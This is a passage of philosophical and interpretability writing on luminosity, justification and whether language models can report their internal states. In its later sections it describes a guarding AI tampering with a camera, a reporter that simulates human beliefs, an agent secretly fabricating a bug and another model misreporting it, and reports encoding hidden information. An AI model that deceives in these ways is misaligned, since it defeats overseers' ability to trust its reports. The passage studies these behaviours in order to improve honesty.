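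### Where a confidence score comes from

Three quantities can be treated as a model's confidence in its answer: the number it writes when asked how sure it is, the output probability of the answer, and a signal in its activations that a probe can read. A model could be well calibrated on one of them and badly miscalibrated on another.

Output probability is the easiest to obtain, but it measures confidence in words rather than facts. Models give fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence, so Fierro and colleagues define belief by comparison with alternative answers. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 each to "1,000,000", "one million" and "1 million", it is 90 per cent confident of the population. To measure confidence in a fact, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of the different ways of stating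 it.

To write its confidence as a number, a model must take another step and turn whatever signal it has into a numeral. The weak link between Martorell and Bianchi's probes and models' ratings of their own happiness suggests that much can get lost in this step, although that result does not show how well models rate their answers. A model may also write "95 per cent" after a question about Paris because questions about Paris are usually easy, without using any signal from its attempt to recall the answer. Singh and colleagues' classifiers similarly needed only names in the prompt.

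Such a shortcut can produce good calibration. A model that is right about capital cities 95 per cent of the time will be perfectly calibrated on them if it writes "95 per cent" after every answer, but that number will not distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. A signal that showed whether the model had recalled or guessed a particular answer would be more useful. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might look for one by separating the mechanisms of recall from those of guessing, and they cite work that suggests this is feasible for some models. If a model's later layers used such a signal, the model would have a way to know that it knows an answer without relying on how hard the question looks.

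### Deciding when to abstain

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain, or decline to answer, but a model that often abstains may be doing so for other reasons. It might decline 200 of the 1,000 questions about cities because they contain unfamiliar spellings, or because its training rewarded caution, as Olmo3.1-32B's training seems to have done for reports of disturbances.

One check is to make the model answer the questions it declined. If Model B declines its 200 guesses, it will get about 100 of them right when forced to answer. A model that declined 200 of the 1,000 questions at random would get about 180 right. The gap between a model's accuracy on the questions it declined and its accuracy on the rest measures how well its abstentions pick out its errors.

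This check cannot show whether the model uses an internal signal of confidence or some feature of the question that correlates with difficulty. To find out, researchers would have to change the signal while keeping the question the same, for example by steering the model along a direction that tracks recall. If lowering the signal made the model decline questions it could still answer correctly when forced to, that would be evidence that abstention depends on the signal. Researchers would also need to rule out a general shift towards refusing, as Lindsey used unrelated questions to rule out a general shift towards answering "yes".

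Even a model that passed these tests would need a threshold for when to answer. Places range from capitals that appear in millions of texts to villages that appear in a handful, and a model's recall presumably declines gradually across that range. A strict threshold would make the model decline some questions whose answers it knows, while a lenient one would let it answer some whose answers it doesn't know. Near the threshold, a model can know a city's population without being in a position to know that it does.

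## What becomes of the demand that justification be accessible

Someone who gives up the KK principle can still hold that people are always able to tell whether their beliefs are justified. Justification looks like a better candidate for luminosity than knowledge does. Whether someone knows a city's population depends partly on the city, but access internalists hold that whatever justifies her belief must be available to her on reflection. This requirement can be stricter or looser:

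- The knowledge demand: whenever a belief is justified, the believer is in a position to know that it is.
- The belief demand: whenever a belief is justified, the believer is in a position to believe, with justification, that it is.
- The ideal demand: whenever a belief is justified, the believer could know that it is if she reflected ideally.
- The clear-case demand: whenever a belief is clearly justified, the believer is in a position to know that it is justified.

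Anyone who meets the knowledge demand meets the other three. The belief demand and the ideal demand are harder to rank, because the belief demand requires less than knowledge from the believer as she is, while the ideal demand requires knowledge from an improved version of her.

None of the four follows from mentalism, since justification could depend entirely on mental states that the believer cannot always detect. In her doctoral thesis, *The Fragile Estate* (2013), Srinivasan accordingly criticizes access internalism but not mentalism.

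### Norms that nobody can always knowingly follow

The knowledge demand makes being justified a luminous condition, so the argument from the cold morning applies to it, given only the added premise that justification can fade gradually. Suppose a woman is waiting at home for a friend who said he would come at six. At ten past six it is rational for her to believe that he is coming, and at midnight it no longer is, but her evidence hardly changes from one second to the next. In the last second in which the belief is rational, she could easily have gone on thinking it rational a second too long, so she is not then in a position to know that it is rational.

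Williamson concludes that people can be subject to a norm of rationality without being able to know what it requires of them. Berker explains that it does not help for an internalist to propose a second kind of rationality whose requirements are always accessible. Beliefs can also gradually stop being rational in that sense, so the argument applies again.

Srinivasan compares our situation to that of Oedipus, who was not in a position to know that the man he killed was his father. She calls this "normative luck", which means failing to do what one ought to do because of blameless ignorance. Many philosophers have tied norms to experience in the hope that nobody could break such norms unknowingly. But if no experience is luminous, people can break even these norms without being at fault. The woman who still expects her friend a second after it stops being rational to do so has an irrational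 belief, but it would be harsh to blame her.

According to Srinivasan, those who find this intolerable could say that what people ought to believe depends on their own beliefs about what they ought to believe. The woman could then hardly be wrong about when to stop expecting her friend. This would protect her from normative luck, but only by making what the norm requires depend largely on her own opinion.

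Berker agrees that Williamson's conclusion about rationality would follow if the argument worked. But he thinks Williamson has merely assumed, as with feelings, that there is no constitutive connection. Williamson also concludes that our access to our own minds differs only in degree from our access to the outside world. Berker objects that Williamson reaches this conclusion about knowledge only by assuming something very similar about belief.

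This shows that Williamson has not refuted a determined internalist, but gives others little reason to believe in the tie. The tie also seems less secure for rationality than for feelings. Two doctors can reflect on the same test results indefinitely and still disagree about whether a diagnosis is rational. Unless the evidence permits both views, one of them is wrong about what is rational to believe.

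### From knowledge to justified belief

Berker has a fallback in case the anti-luminosity argument succeeds. He calls a condition "lustrous" if, whenever it holds, the subject is in a position to believe with justification that it holds. Being lustrous requires more than brightness, which requires only belief, but less than luminosity. The belief demand is that being justified must be lustrous.

Williamson's argument does not carry over to lustrous conditions, because its margin for error comes from safety. Unlike a safe belief, a justified belief can be false. Berker could be justified in believing that a book was on his desk at home even if a burglar had just taken it. Similarly, for a few milliseconds after the woman on the cold morning stops feeling cold, she may still be justified in believing that she feels cold.

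Smithies, in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, nevertheless extends the argument to a stricter, two-way version of the belief demand. This version requires that whenever a belief is justified, the believer can justifiably believe that it is, and that whenever it is not, she can justifiably believe that it is not. An internalist who blames people for unjustified beliefs has reason to want both halves, since it seems unfair to blame someone who could not tell that her belief was unjustified.

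Smithies first shows that on the two-way version, nobody can have justification for a false belief about whether she is justified. If someone had justification to believe that her belief was justified when it was not, she would also have justification to believe that it was not justified. She could then justifiably believe a contradiction, which is implausible.

Truth does not yet bring a margin for error. Someone who looks at the only real barn among many fakes has a true and justified belief that it is a barn, even though she would have been wrong about the next one. Smithies therefore adds a premise about what beliefs are based on:

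*A belief is justified only if the evidence that justifies it is present in every similar case in which the believer is about as confident.*

He supports this with an example about colour. Someone's experience may represent a precise shade, red-48, even though she cannot tell it from red-47 or red-49 when she sees them one after another. She can justifiably believe that she is experiencing red, but not red-48, because she would have believed the same if the shade had been red-47. Safety cannot explain this contrast in general. Someone who hallucinates a bloody dagger can justifiably believe that something in front of her is red, but not that it is red-48. Both beliefs are false, so neither is safe.

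The last premise is that when a condition satisfies the two-way demand, the evidence that justifies someone in believing it holds is the fact that it holds. That evidence must be present in all similar cases in which she is about as confident, so the condition must hold in those cases too. If her confidence changes little from case to case, justified belief about the condition has a margin for error, and a gradual series of cases refutes the two-way demand just as it refutes luminosity.

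The original, one-way form of the belief demand therefore survives, but the two-way form fails if both of Smithies's premises are true. A critic could deny that the neighbouring cases are similar in the relevant way. Smithies accepts that judgements about which cases are close depend partly on judgements about which beliefs are justified, as Williamson accepts for knowledge.

### What an ideal believer could know

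Smithies defends a version of the ideal demand, so he does not think these arguments defeat access internalism. He distinguishes two ways of being in a position to know something. A person is in an *epistemic* position to know it if she meets every requirement that concerns her evidence. To be in a *doxastic* position to know it, she must also be able to use that evidence properly. On his view, someone who sees red-48 has evidence that her experience represents red-48, so she may be in an epistemic position to know this. But she could so easily mistake the shade for its neighbours that she is not in a doxastic position to know it.

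Smithies makes the same distinction for similarity. Two cases are doxastically close if the person treats her evidence as nearly the same in both, and epistemically close if her evidence really is nearly the same. Consecutive moments of the cold morning are all doxastically close. But Smithies argues that if there is a last moment at which the woman feels cold, her evidence changes radically between that moment and the next, even though she does not respond to the change. The series of epistemically close cases breaks there, so the argument cannot proceed step by step from dawn to noon.

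To apply his argument to the ideal demand, Williamson would need a premise that mixes the two notions, namely that a person's limited powers of discrimination restrict what her evidence puts her in a position to know. Smithies rejects this premise because he introduced the notion of an epistemic position to set such limits aside.

His reply may cover too many states. If people's limits do not count, someone who sees a tree might always be in an epistemic position to know that she is seeing it and not hallucinating. Smithies answers that seeing depends on how the experience was caused, and a demon could interfere with the causes undetectably. He also argues that if people were always in an epistemic position to know when they could not know something, no false belief could be justified. Nobody can know a falsehood, so someone who falsely believed that a barn was ahead would have justification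 to believe that she could not know it, and this would undermine her justification for believing in the barn. Few philosophers accept that false beliefs are never justified, so Smithies limits the ideal demand to states such as experiences, which do not depend on the outside world in this way.

Smithies later developed these ideas in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), where he takes a person's evidence to consist of facts about her conscious mental life. Byrne (2021), in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, objects that a fact can make a belief justified without being part of the believer's evidence. Suppose a certain brain state, which normally occurs only when there is a cat in front of Smithies, justifies him in believing that a cat is there. If the fact that he is in this state were part of his evidence, its probability on his evidence would be 1, and he would be justified in believing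 it. But he isn't justified in believing anything so specific about his brain.

Byrne also doubts that we can set abilities aside so completely. Infants and many animals learn about the world through perception but lack the concepts to think about their own experiences. Byrne says that a creature is not in a position to know something if it would have to drastically improve its concepts to know it.

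A similar issue arises for beliefs about one's own beliefs. Gertler (2021), in *Book Symposium*, points out that someone may believe a proposition while misleading evidence, such as a faulty memory, makes it rational for her to think she does not believe it. Smithies replies that this combination is rational only by standards that allow for human limitations, and that an ideally rational thinker would know all her beliefs.

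The argument thus does not refute the ideal demand, but that demand no longer describes anything an actual believer can do. It implies that an ideal thinker with the same evidence as the woman waiting for her friend would know when to stop expecting him, but the woman herself may be unable to use that fact.

### Justification as ignorance

Sven Rosenkranz tries to make justification luminous without idealising the believer. In *Justification as Ignorance* (2021), he proposes that a person has justification for a proposition if and only if she is not in a position to know that she is not in a position to know it. If K stands for "she is in a position to know that" and J for "she has justification to believe that", then

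Jp ↔ ¬K¬Kp.

Suppose a woman parks her car and goes shopping, and a thief takes the car while she is away. She is not in a position to know that the car is where she left it, because it isn't. But she has no way of knowing that she lacks this knowledge, so on Rosenkranz's account her belief is still justified.

In *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, Martin Smith continues the example so that her justification fades. From the pavement, she sees a car approaching and makes out its colour, then its make, bumper stickers and number plate, all of them familiar. By the time it passes her, she can tell that it is either her own car or a near-perfect copy. She is now in a position to know that she cannot know that her car is where she parked it, so she no longer has justification to believe that it is there.

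The standard argument relies on the claim that, a moment after she last has justification, she could easily have believed that she still had it. Rosenkranz shows that this false belief is impossible if she is doing everything she can to settle the question. At that later moment, she is in a position to know that she cannot know where her car is. Since she is doing all she can, she actually knows this, and she cannot know it while believing that she is in no position to know it.

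If she believed that she still had justification, this belief would prevent her from knowing that she could not know where her car was, and so she would still have justification. In Martin Smith's words, the belief is "in a way, self-fulfilling". She therefore does not need to be able to detect the exact moment at which her justification disappears. The connection between the belief and the justification is constitutive, but it follows from fairly modest assumptions about knowledge.

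Martin Smith gives a reason to be wary of this result. The same reasoning would also protect the condition of *not* being in a position to know something from the standard argument, and that condition is plainly not luminous, as Rosenkranz agrees. The woman whose car has been stolen is not in a position to know that it is where she left it, but she is also not in a position to know that she lacks this knowledge. So the failure of the standard argument for a condition is weak evidence that the condition is luminous.

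He then revises the argument. The standard version assumes that someone who believes that a condition holds could easily have believed it a moment later. His version assumes instead that someone who does *not* believe that it holds could easily have failed to believe it a moment earlier. Both assumptions rest on the same fact, that the changes are too small for people's beliefs to follow them perfectly. Let c_k be the last case in which the condition holds. There are two possibilities:

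1. She believes in c_{k+1} that the condition holds. This belief is false and the case is very similar, so by safety she does not know in c_k that the condition holds.
2. She does not believe it in c_{k+1}. Then she could easily have failed to believe it in c_k. There is therefore a possible case, almost identical to c_k, in which the condition holds but she does not believe it, and so does not know it.

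Either way, there is some case in which the condition holds and the woman does not know it, although she is doing all she can. Luminosity covers merely possible cases too, so this refutes it. Because of the built-in tie, she cannot think she has justification when she lacks it, but she can still have justification without believing she does.

The revision also affects the dispute over feeling cold. Berker's weaker connection allows that a careful subject might feel cold without believing it. Martin Smith's version relies on this possibility, so a defender of luminosity would need the stronger "if and only if" connection.

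Rosenkranz could try to close this gap for justification as well, by arguing that a subject who has done all she can always believes that she has justification when she does. Martin Smith sketches such an argument, but notes that it requires much more controversial assumptions. One is that whenever she lacks a certain belief, she is in a position to know that she lacks it. That is itself a luminosity claim, so the defence would depend on the kind of claim that Williamson disputes.

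### Clear cases and internal causes

A more common response to Williamson is to limit the claim to clear cases. Smithies mentions Keith DeRose, John Hawthorne, Earl Conee, Baron Reed and Ernest Sosa, who suggest in different ways that people can know they are in a state if they are in it intensely enough, or safely, or determinately. Williamson dismisses this as "a pointless compromise".

The argument does not apply to the clear-case demand, as long as clear cases are far enough from the boundary. A belief that is only just clearly justified may not be clearly justified in the most similar cases, but it is still justified in them. The argument would apply only if the demand also required that the believer be able to know that her case is *clear*, since clarity can fade gradually too.

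The retreat no longer supports internalism. Schoenfield (2015), in *Internalism without Luminosity*, points out that people can usually tell whether there is a medium-sized object in front of them in good light, just as they can usually tell what their experiences are like. If being usually knowable were enough, facts about the outside world could justify beliefs just as well as experiences do. It doesn't help that people have a special way of learning about their experiences, introspection, because they also have a special way of recognising faces, and nobody thinks that justification depends only on faces.

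Schoenfield therefore defends a moderate internalism that does not rely on access. She imagines the American revolutionary Paul Revere and his friends planning to light one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. When someone suggests that the British might use decoys, the group begins to doubt the plan. Their doubt confuses John Hancock, because the plan mentions only how the British are really coming. The others can answer that they expect Revere, once he has adopted the plan, to light the lanterns according to how the British *appear* to be coming.

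She draws two principles from the example. People should not adopt a plan if they expect that doing so will lead them to act on a different plan with bad results. And whatever plan they adopt, they should expect to end up acting on a version of it stated in terms of their internal states, because these are the more immediate causes of what they do. So a plan for forming beliefs is acceptable only if people can expect its internal version to lead to true beliefs. For this to hold, Revere only has to act on how things look to him, which does not require introspection.

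Schoenfield suggests extending this to blame. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci proposes that people praise and blame each other's beliefs to change how others form them. If decoys mislead someone who is following a good plan as well as she can, blaming her would only encourage her to give up a plan we want her to keep. Blame should therefore depend on whether she acted on the internal version.

Schoenfield does not claim that justification itself depends only on internal states, and she acknowledges that her argument relies on ordinary assumptions about human psychology. She criticises Schafer's earlier argument from planning for requiring luminosity. In *Epistemic Planning, Epistemic Internalism, and Luminosity*, Schafer (2017) replies that planning supports a modest internalism compatible with Williamson's argument.

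### A medical answer just above the threshold

Suppose a user asks a language model whether ibuprofen can raise blood lithium levels, and the model answers that it can. A signal inside the model, ranging from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the model's evidence supports the answer. Suppose also that an answer is justified if and only if the signal exceeds 0.80, and that the signal is 0.805 in this case. Later layers read the signal with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.02. When the reading is above 0.80, the model gives the answer and takes it to be justified.

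At 0.805 the model does this about 60 per cent of the time. At 0.795, where the answer is not justified, it does so about 40 per cent of the time. So at 0.805 the model's belief that its answer is justified could easily have been false, and the model is not in a position to know that the answer is justified. The knowledge demand then implies that the answer is not justified after all.

A defender of the knowledge demand cannot meet it by raising the standard. If the standard rises, say, from 0.80 to 0.84, the model can know that the signal exceeds 0.80 whenever an answer is justified. But the demand requires the model to know that its answer meets the true standard, which is now 0.84, and at 0.845 it cannot know that the signal exceeds 0.84. Raising the standard to 0.88 creates the same problem just above 0.88. After five increases of 0.04, the standard is 1, which the signal can never exceed,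 so no answer is justified.

Developers may still have good reason to make the model more cautious. In Schoenfield's terms, if they plan for the model to answer when its evidence is strong enough, they should expect it to answer when its reading of the evidence is high enough. Requiring a reading above 0.84 would reduce how often the model gives an unjustified answer at 0.795 from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent. It would also make the model withhold its answer about 96 per cent of the time at 0.805, where the evidence would still justify answering.

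A pharmacist is in the same position as the model. Suppose she learned about ibuprofen and lithium as a student and has been forgetting what she learned. There is a last day on which her memory justifies her in giving the answer, and on that day she is not in a position to know that it does. If we required that knowledge for justification, we would have to conclude, step by step, that nothing she remembers is justified. If failing the knowledge demand showed that models lack justification, it would show the same about pharmacists.

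The belief demand is easier for the model to meet. A reading above 0.80 gives it some reason to believe that its answer is justified, and if Berker is right, that belief can be justified without being safe, so the answer can count as justified. On the two-way version, Smithies's premise about basing counts against the model, because it would often have had the same belief about itself at 0.795. Applied strictly, the premise also threatens the medical answer itself, whether it comes from the model or the pharmacist, because each would often have given the same answer on evidence that was slightly too weak.

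Under the ideal demand, we can imagine replacing the noisy reading with an exact comparator. The improved model would know that the signal was above 0.80, so the answer meets the demand. But this assumes that the signal is evidence that the model *has*, and Byrne's example of the brain state suggests that it may not be. On Smithies's later theory, evidence consists of facts about conscious mental life, so a model without consciousness would have no evidence, and therefore no justification, however accurately it read the signal.

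The clear-case demand does not apply at 0.805, so it gives no reason to deny that the answer is justified. It does apply at 0.90, which is five standard deviations above the standard. This model meets the demand there, because it would almost never take its answer to be justified in a similar case where it was not. A model whose later layers could not read the signal at all would fail the demand even at 0.99. A pharmacist who has just looked up the interaction can usually tell that she has good grounds for her answer. Some models may be unable to tell this about their own answers, since several self-report experiments found information inside a model that did not reach its answers.

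## Whether models can always report what they represent

A person who asks a model about itself wants the model to have an answer and wants that answer to be true, but one can hold without the other. In *Privileged access without luminosity*, the philosopher Merlo calls these availability and authority. Availability means that one can know the states one is in, and authority means that one's beliefs about one's own states are right.

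### Authority and availability

Ordinary conversation relies on both authority and availability. If a woman says she is in pain, people trust her authority and usually believe her unless they doubt her sincerity. If they want to find out whether she is in pain, they ask her and expect her to know, because they trust that her pain is available to her. Merlo limits both claims to rational subjects who have the relevant concepts and whose judgement is unimpaired.

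The anti-luminosity argument does not undermine authority. In the last moment that the woman feels cold, she is not in a position to know that she does, but she may have suspended judgement instead of believing something false. Merlo thinks a rational subject might well do so when she feels too warm to believe that she feels cold and too cold to believe that she doesn't. A follower of Williamson could stipulate that the woman never suspends judgement, but the argument would then be much less interesting.

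A readout in a language model could also suspend judgement. Suppose it measures a projection with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.01, and the condition is again that the projection exceeds 0.705. The readout outputs "yes" only if it measures at least 0.745, outputs "no" only if it measures at most 0.665, and otherwise gives no answer. It gains authority, because a false "yes" requires an error of at least four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000. But it loses availability. When the projection is 0.71, the condition holds, yet the readout outputs "yes" in only about two of every 10,000 measurements.

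Merlo distinguishes two kinds of availability:

- Rigid availability: there are some states that one can know whenever one is in them, in normal circumstances.
- Flexible availability: in any normal circumstances, there are some states that one can know one is in.

Rigid availability is close to luminosity, so the anti-luminosity argument threatens it. The argument does not threaten flexible availability, which allows the states a person can know to differ from one moment to the next. Merlo proposes replacing Williamson's "cognitive home" with a "cognitive halo", meaning that a person always has access to some states, but not always the same ones.

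Flexible availability is a weak claim by itself, since it would be true if people always knew only that they felt something. Merlo therefore adds that knowing the available states must be enough to give a satisfactory answer to every ordinary question about one's mental life, such as "How cold do you feel?" or "What do you want?" He compares this to owning a very good weather station. If the wind is blowing at 12.43 miles an hour, the owner may know only that its speed is between 12.3 and 12.5. She doesn't know every exact fact about the wind, but there is no aspect of the weather she knows nothing about. Merlo claims only that people could have such comprehensive access even if Williamson is right, not that they do have it.

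### Coarse reports and exact states

Merlo suggests that when the woman can't know that she feels cold, she may still know that she feels "barely cold". But if feeling barely cold is a way of feeling cold, the two feelings end at the same moment, so the belief that she feels barely cold is no safer than the belief that she feels cold. The example needs a description that covers both sides of the boundary, such as "I'm about at the point where I stop feeling cold", which is still true a moment later.

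The readout can do something similar by reporting a range. If it measures 0.713, it reports that the projection is between 0.673 and 0.753. A range that extends 0.04 either side of the measurement is wrong only about six times in 100,000, whatever the projection is. The range has to move with the measurement, because the argument still applies at the edges of a fixed condition, such as being between 0.65 and 0.75.

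A range may not be precise enough for the user. If a system must act whenever the projection exceeds 0.705, a report of "between 0.673 and 0.753" doesn't show whether it should act. Merlo's standard is whether an answer would satisfy someone in ordinary conversation, and an engineer who has set an exact threshold may want a more precise answer.

According to Merlo, the argument actually rules out knowledge of our most specific states. He calls a condition maximally specific if it distinguishes between any two mentally different cases. Suppose the woman believes that she is in one such condition. If she had been slightly different in any mental respect, she would have been in another condition, but she would probably have been almost as confident that she was in the first. By confidence safety, she does not know that she is in it. The same reasoning applies to almost every case of the condition,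 because a maximally specific condition has no cases far from its boundary.

The reasoning also applies to conditions that are merely very specific. Suppose cases count as similar when they differ by at most δ. Then nobody can know that a condition holds if every case where it holds is within δ of a case where it doesn't. Merlo allows for exceptions, since an infallible neuroscientist might tell the woman exactly what state she is in, and would have told her something else if her state had been different. A tool that printed a model's activations could give the model the same kind of information.

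Without such a tool, a model could not state its exact activation in reasonable time. An activation with 4,096 components, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so a complete report could take 3,856 tokens, and the model would compute new activations at each one. Merlo thinks that defenders of privileged access can accept this kind of limit, just as a painting is open to view even though nobody can see the atoms on its surface.

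He also suggests that what someone ought to believe may depend only on the coarser states that she can know. Access internalists would then not have to claim that she can know every detail of her states. But a belief could still gradually gain or lose justification as those coarser states changed, so the knowledge demand would still fail near the boundary between justified and unjustified belief.

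### Asking a model what it knows

People who hope that models can report what they represent mostly want reports of facts that matter to people, and few of those facts require exact activations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) stated this hope early and explicitly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by choosing among sequences of actions, many too complicated for people to follow. A model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence. The system then chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

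The system might choose a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the resulting video correctly, it must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions people can answer confidently and hope that it answers harder ones honestly. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representations into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are in the vault, a robber's bag or somewhere else. The other is a human simulator,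 which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data cannot favour the translator. They disagree when tampering fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the training data contains people's mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

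This problem differs from luminosity because the reporter has to answer that the diamond is gone, not that the predictor represents it as gone. It could do this without any beliefs about the predictor's states, so it might succeed even if none of those states were luminous. Conversely, the predictor might be in a position to know all its own states while its reporter merely imitated people.

A model may fail to report something it represents for at least four reasons. The state may be too near a cut-off for the model to classify it. There may be no route from the representation to words. Training may have taught the model to deny the state. Or there may be no concept that fits what the model represents. The anti-luminosity argument concerns only the first reason, while the experiments on unexpressed knowledge mostly concern the others.

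### Answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what models can express with what their activations contain. It paired each correct answer with each plausible wrong answer and measured knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. For example, two correct wordings and five wrong answers make ten pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in eight of them, the measure is 0.8.

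External scores for an answer use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it gives to the answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations as it processes the question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers more accurately than any external score does.

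They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, record labels and book authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The internal measure was higher than every external one in all three models, by an average of 40 per cent. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent would be missing from 1,000 samples only about one time in twenty, so most of these correct answers were probably less likely than that.

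This does not show that the model represented the correct answer while producing wrong ones. The probe read activations that arose after the researchers supplied the answer. The model may be like a person who can't recall a name but recognises it when someone else says it.

The comparison with the probability of "True" is closer to a failure of self-report. The model is given the proposed answer, and its activations carry evidence about whether that answer is correct, but the model uses this evidence less well in its verdict than the probe does. The probe had the advantage of being trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, and similar training might improve the model's verdicts.

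Gekhman and colleagues could use some of this knowledge by letting the probe choose among the sampled answers, which raised accuracy by 12 per cent relative to the model's usual answers. They estimate that a further 40 per cent gain was out of reach because the model never produced the correct answers the probe would have chosen.

### Which representations can reach words

Researchers at Anthropic looked for the representations that a model is able to put into words. Their method, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an activation affects the tokens that the model is likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated the average effect over 1,000 prompts:

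J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the final activation at the same token or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by W, the matrix that turns final activations into scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more disposed to say "spider" at some point. Because the effect is an average over many contexts, the method picks out concepts that the model is generally able to mention.

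The researchers then split the vector for each concept into a verbalisable part, built from 16 of these directions, and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the verbalisable part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but it had most of the influence on the model's reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another in its activations. Swapping only the verbalisable parts made the new item one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size. The rate for remainders fell to zero when they also stopped later layers from rebuilding the verbalisable part.

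Variance measures how much of a vector lies in certain directions, not how many facts it contains, so these figures do not mean that a model cannot report 93 per cent of what it represents. The model could name the sport through the small verbalisable part.

The same information can also become something the model can put into words when a question requires it. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were about the same length, and broke its own lines in the right place. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

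The model is somewhat like the distracted person who could notice her pain by attending to it. The line length was available, but the lens did not show it until someone asked. Since the exchange affected the answer but not the line breaks, the model may use separate representations for the two tasks. Its answer could then be right about one representation and wrong about the other.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such silent processing to the way the brain adjusts a person's posture while she reads. The researchers call tasks like breaking lines automatic. They warn that harmful behaviour might also become automatic if training reinforced it enough, and that their method would then miss it.

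### Denials and missing concepts

A model might deny a state even though information about that state reaches its later layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a fading "yes" signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the signal also appeared in two larger models. Its cause is unknown, but preference training made OLMo more reluctant to report disturbances.

A model's denial that it is in some state does not count against the luminosity of that state. A model that has learned to answer "no" might still be in a position to know that the true answer is "yes", just as a person who lies about being in pain knows that she is in pain. People can rely on a model's reports only if the model is honest as well as able to know its states.

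Training can also create internal reactions that the model does not voice. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 choices between two options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and noted which it preferred. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it committed to the other option. Straight afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more strongly than it did for the model before its later training. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. Someone reading the lens could see a conflict that did not appear in the model's text.

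Another problem is that a model may represent something people have no concept for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Suppose the predictor combines a faint vibration, a voltage and a shadow into one quantity that reliably forecasts when the camera will fail. People have no word for this quantity, so even an honest reporter would have to explain it through its consequences.

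The Jacobian lens has a simpler version of the problem, since it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The researchers have developed ways to find directions for longer phrases, though they expect these could be improved. They also found some readings they could not interpret.

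A new word would help only if the model could learn when to apply it. Merlo makes a related point about recognitional concepts, which a person has only if she can recognise what they refer to. Nobody can have such a concept of a maximally specific state, because nobody could reliably tell it from very similar states. A person can still refer to it as "the exact state I am in now", but that phrase does not tell a listener what the state is like. The predictor's warning quantity could be much easier to name if its high and low values are far enough apart for the reporter to distinguish.

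### Training better reports and reading activations directly

If training can discourage reports, it may also encourage them. The Anthropic researchers tried to make Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks and interrupted each one with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They had the model write reflections based on ethical principles, then trained it to give such reflections without seeing the principles. They never trained it directly to finish the tasks.

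In one test, the model received the record of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one instead. The model then had to write a progress summary without being prompted to reflect. Another model graded the summaries from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, so the improvement seems to have depended on those concepts.

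The test used only 27 records, and the fabrication was visible in the text of each one, so the model could admit it without detecting anything about its own activations. The result suggests that training can make a model more likely to disclose information it can already report, which would help with trained denial. It does not show that training can enable a model to report a hidden state that it previously could not.

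*All Quiet on the Neural Front* offers more direct evidence of such a route, because a model trained to name an internal state did so without error. That kind of training needs correct labels for the state, which researchers have when they created the state themselves. For naturally arising states, they would have to rely on a probe or human judgement, and the model might learn to copy the mistakes of either. The human simulator would arise in much the same way.

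Researchers can instead read the activations without asking the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several methods that produce free text. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe it. Another trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. A third trains a system to turn an activation into text and reconstruct the activation from that text alone.

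These methods can express relationships that a list of single words cannot, but they require more computation and can produce descriptions that have no basis in the activation. Accurately reconstructing the activation from the text gives some protection against this, since the text must then carry information about the activation. But the text might encode this information in a way that misleads a human reader, just as an innocent-looking sentence can contain a secret message.

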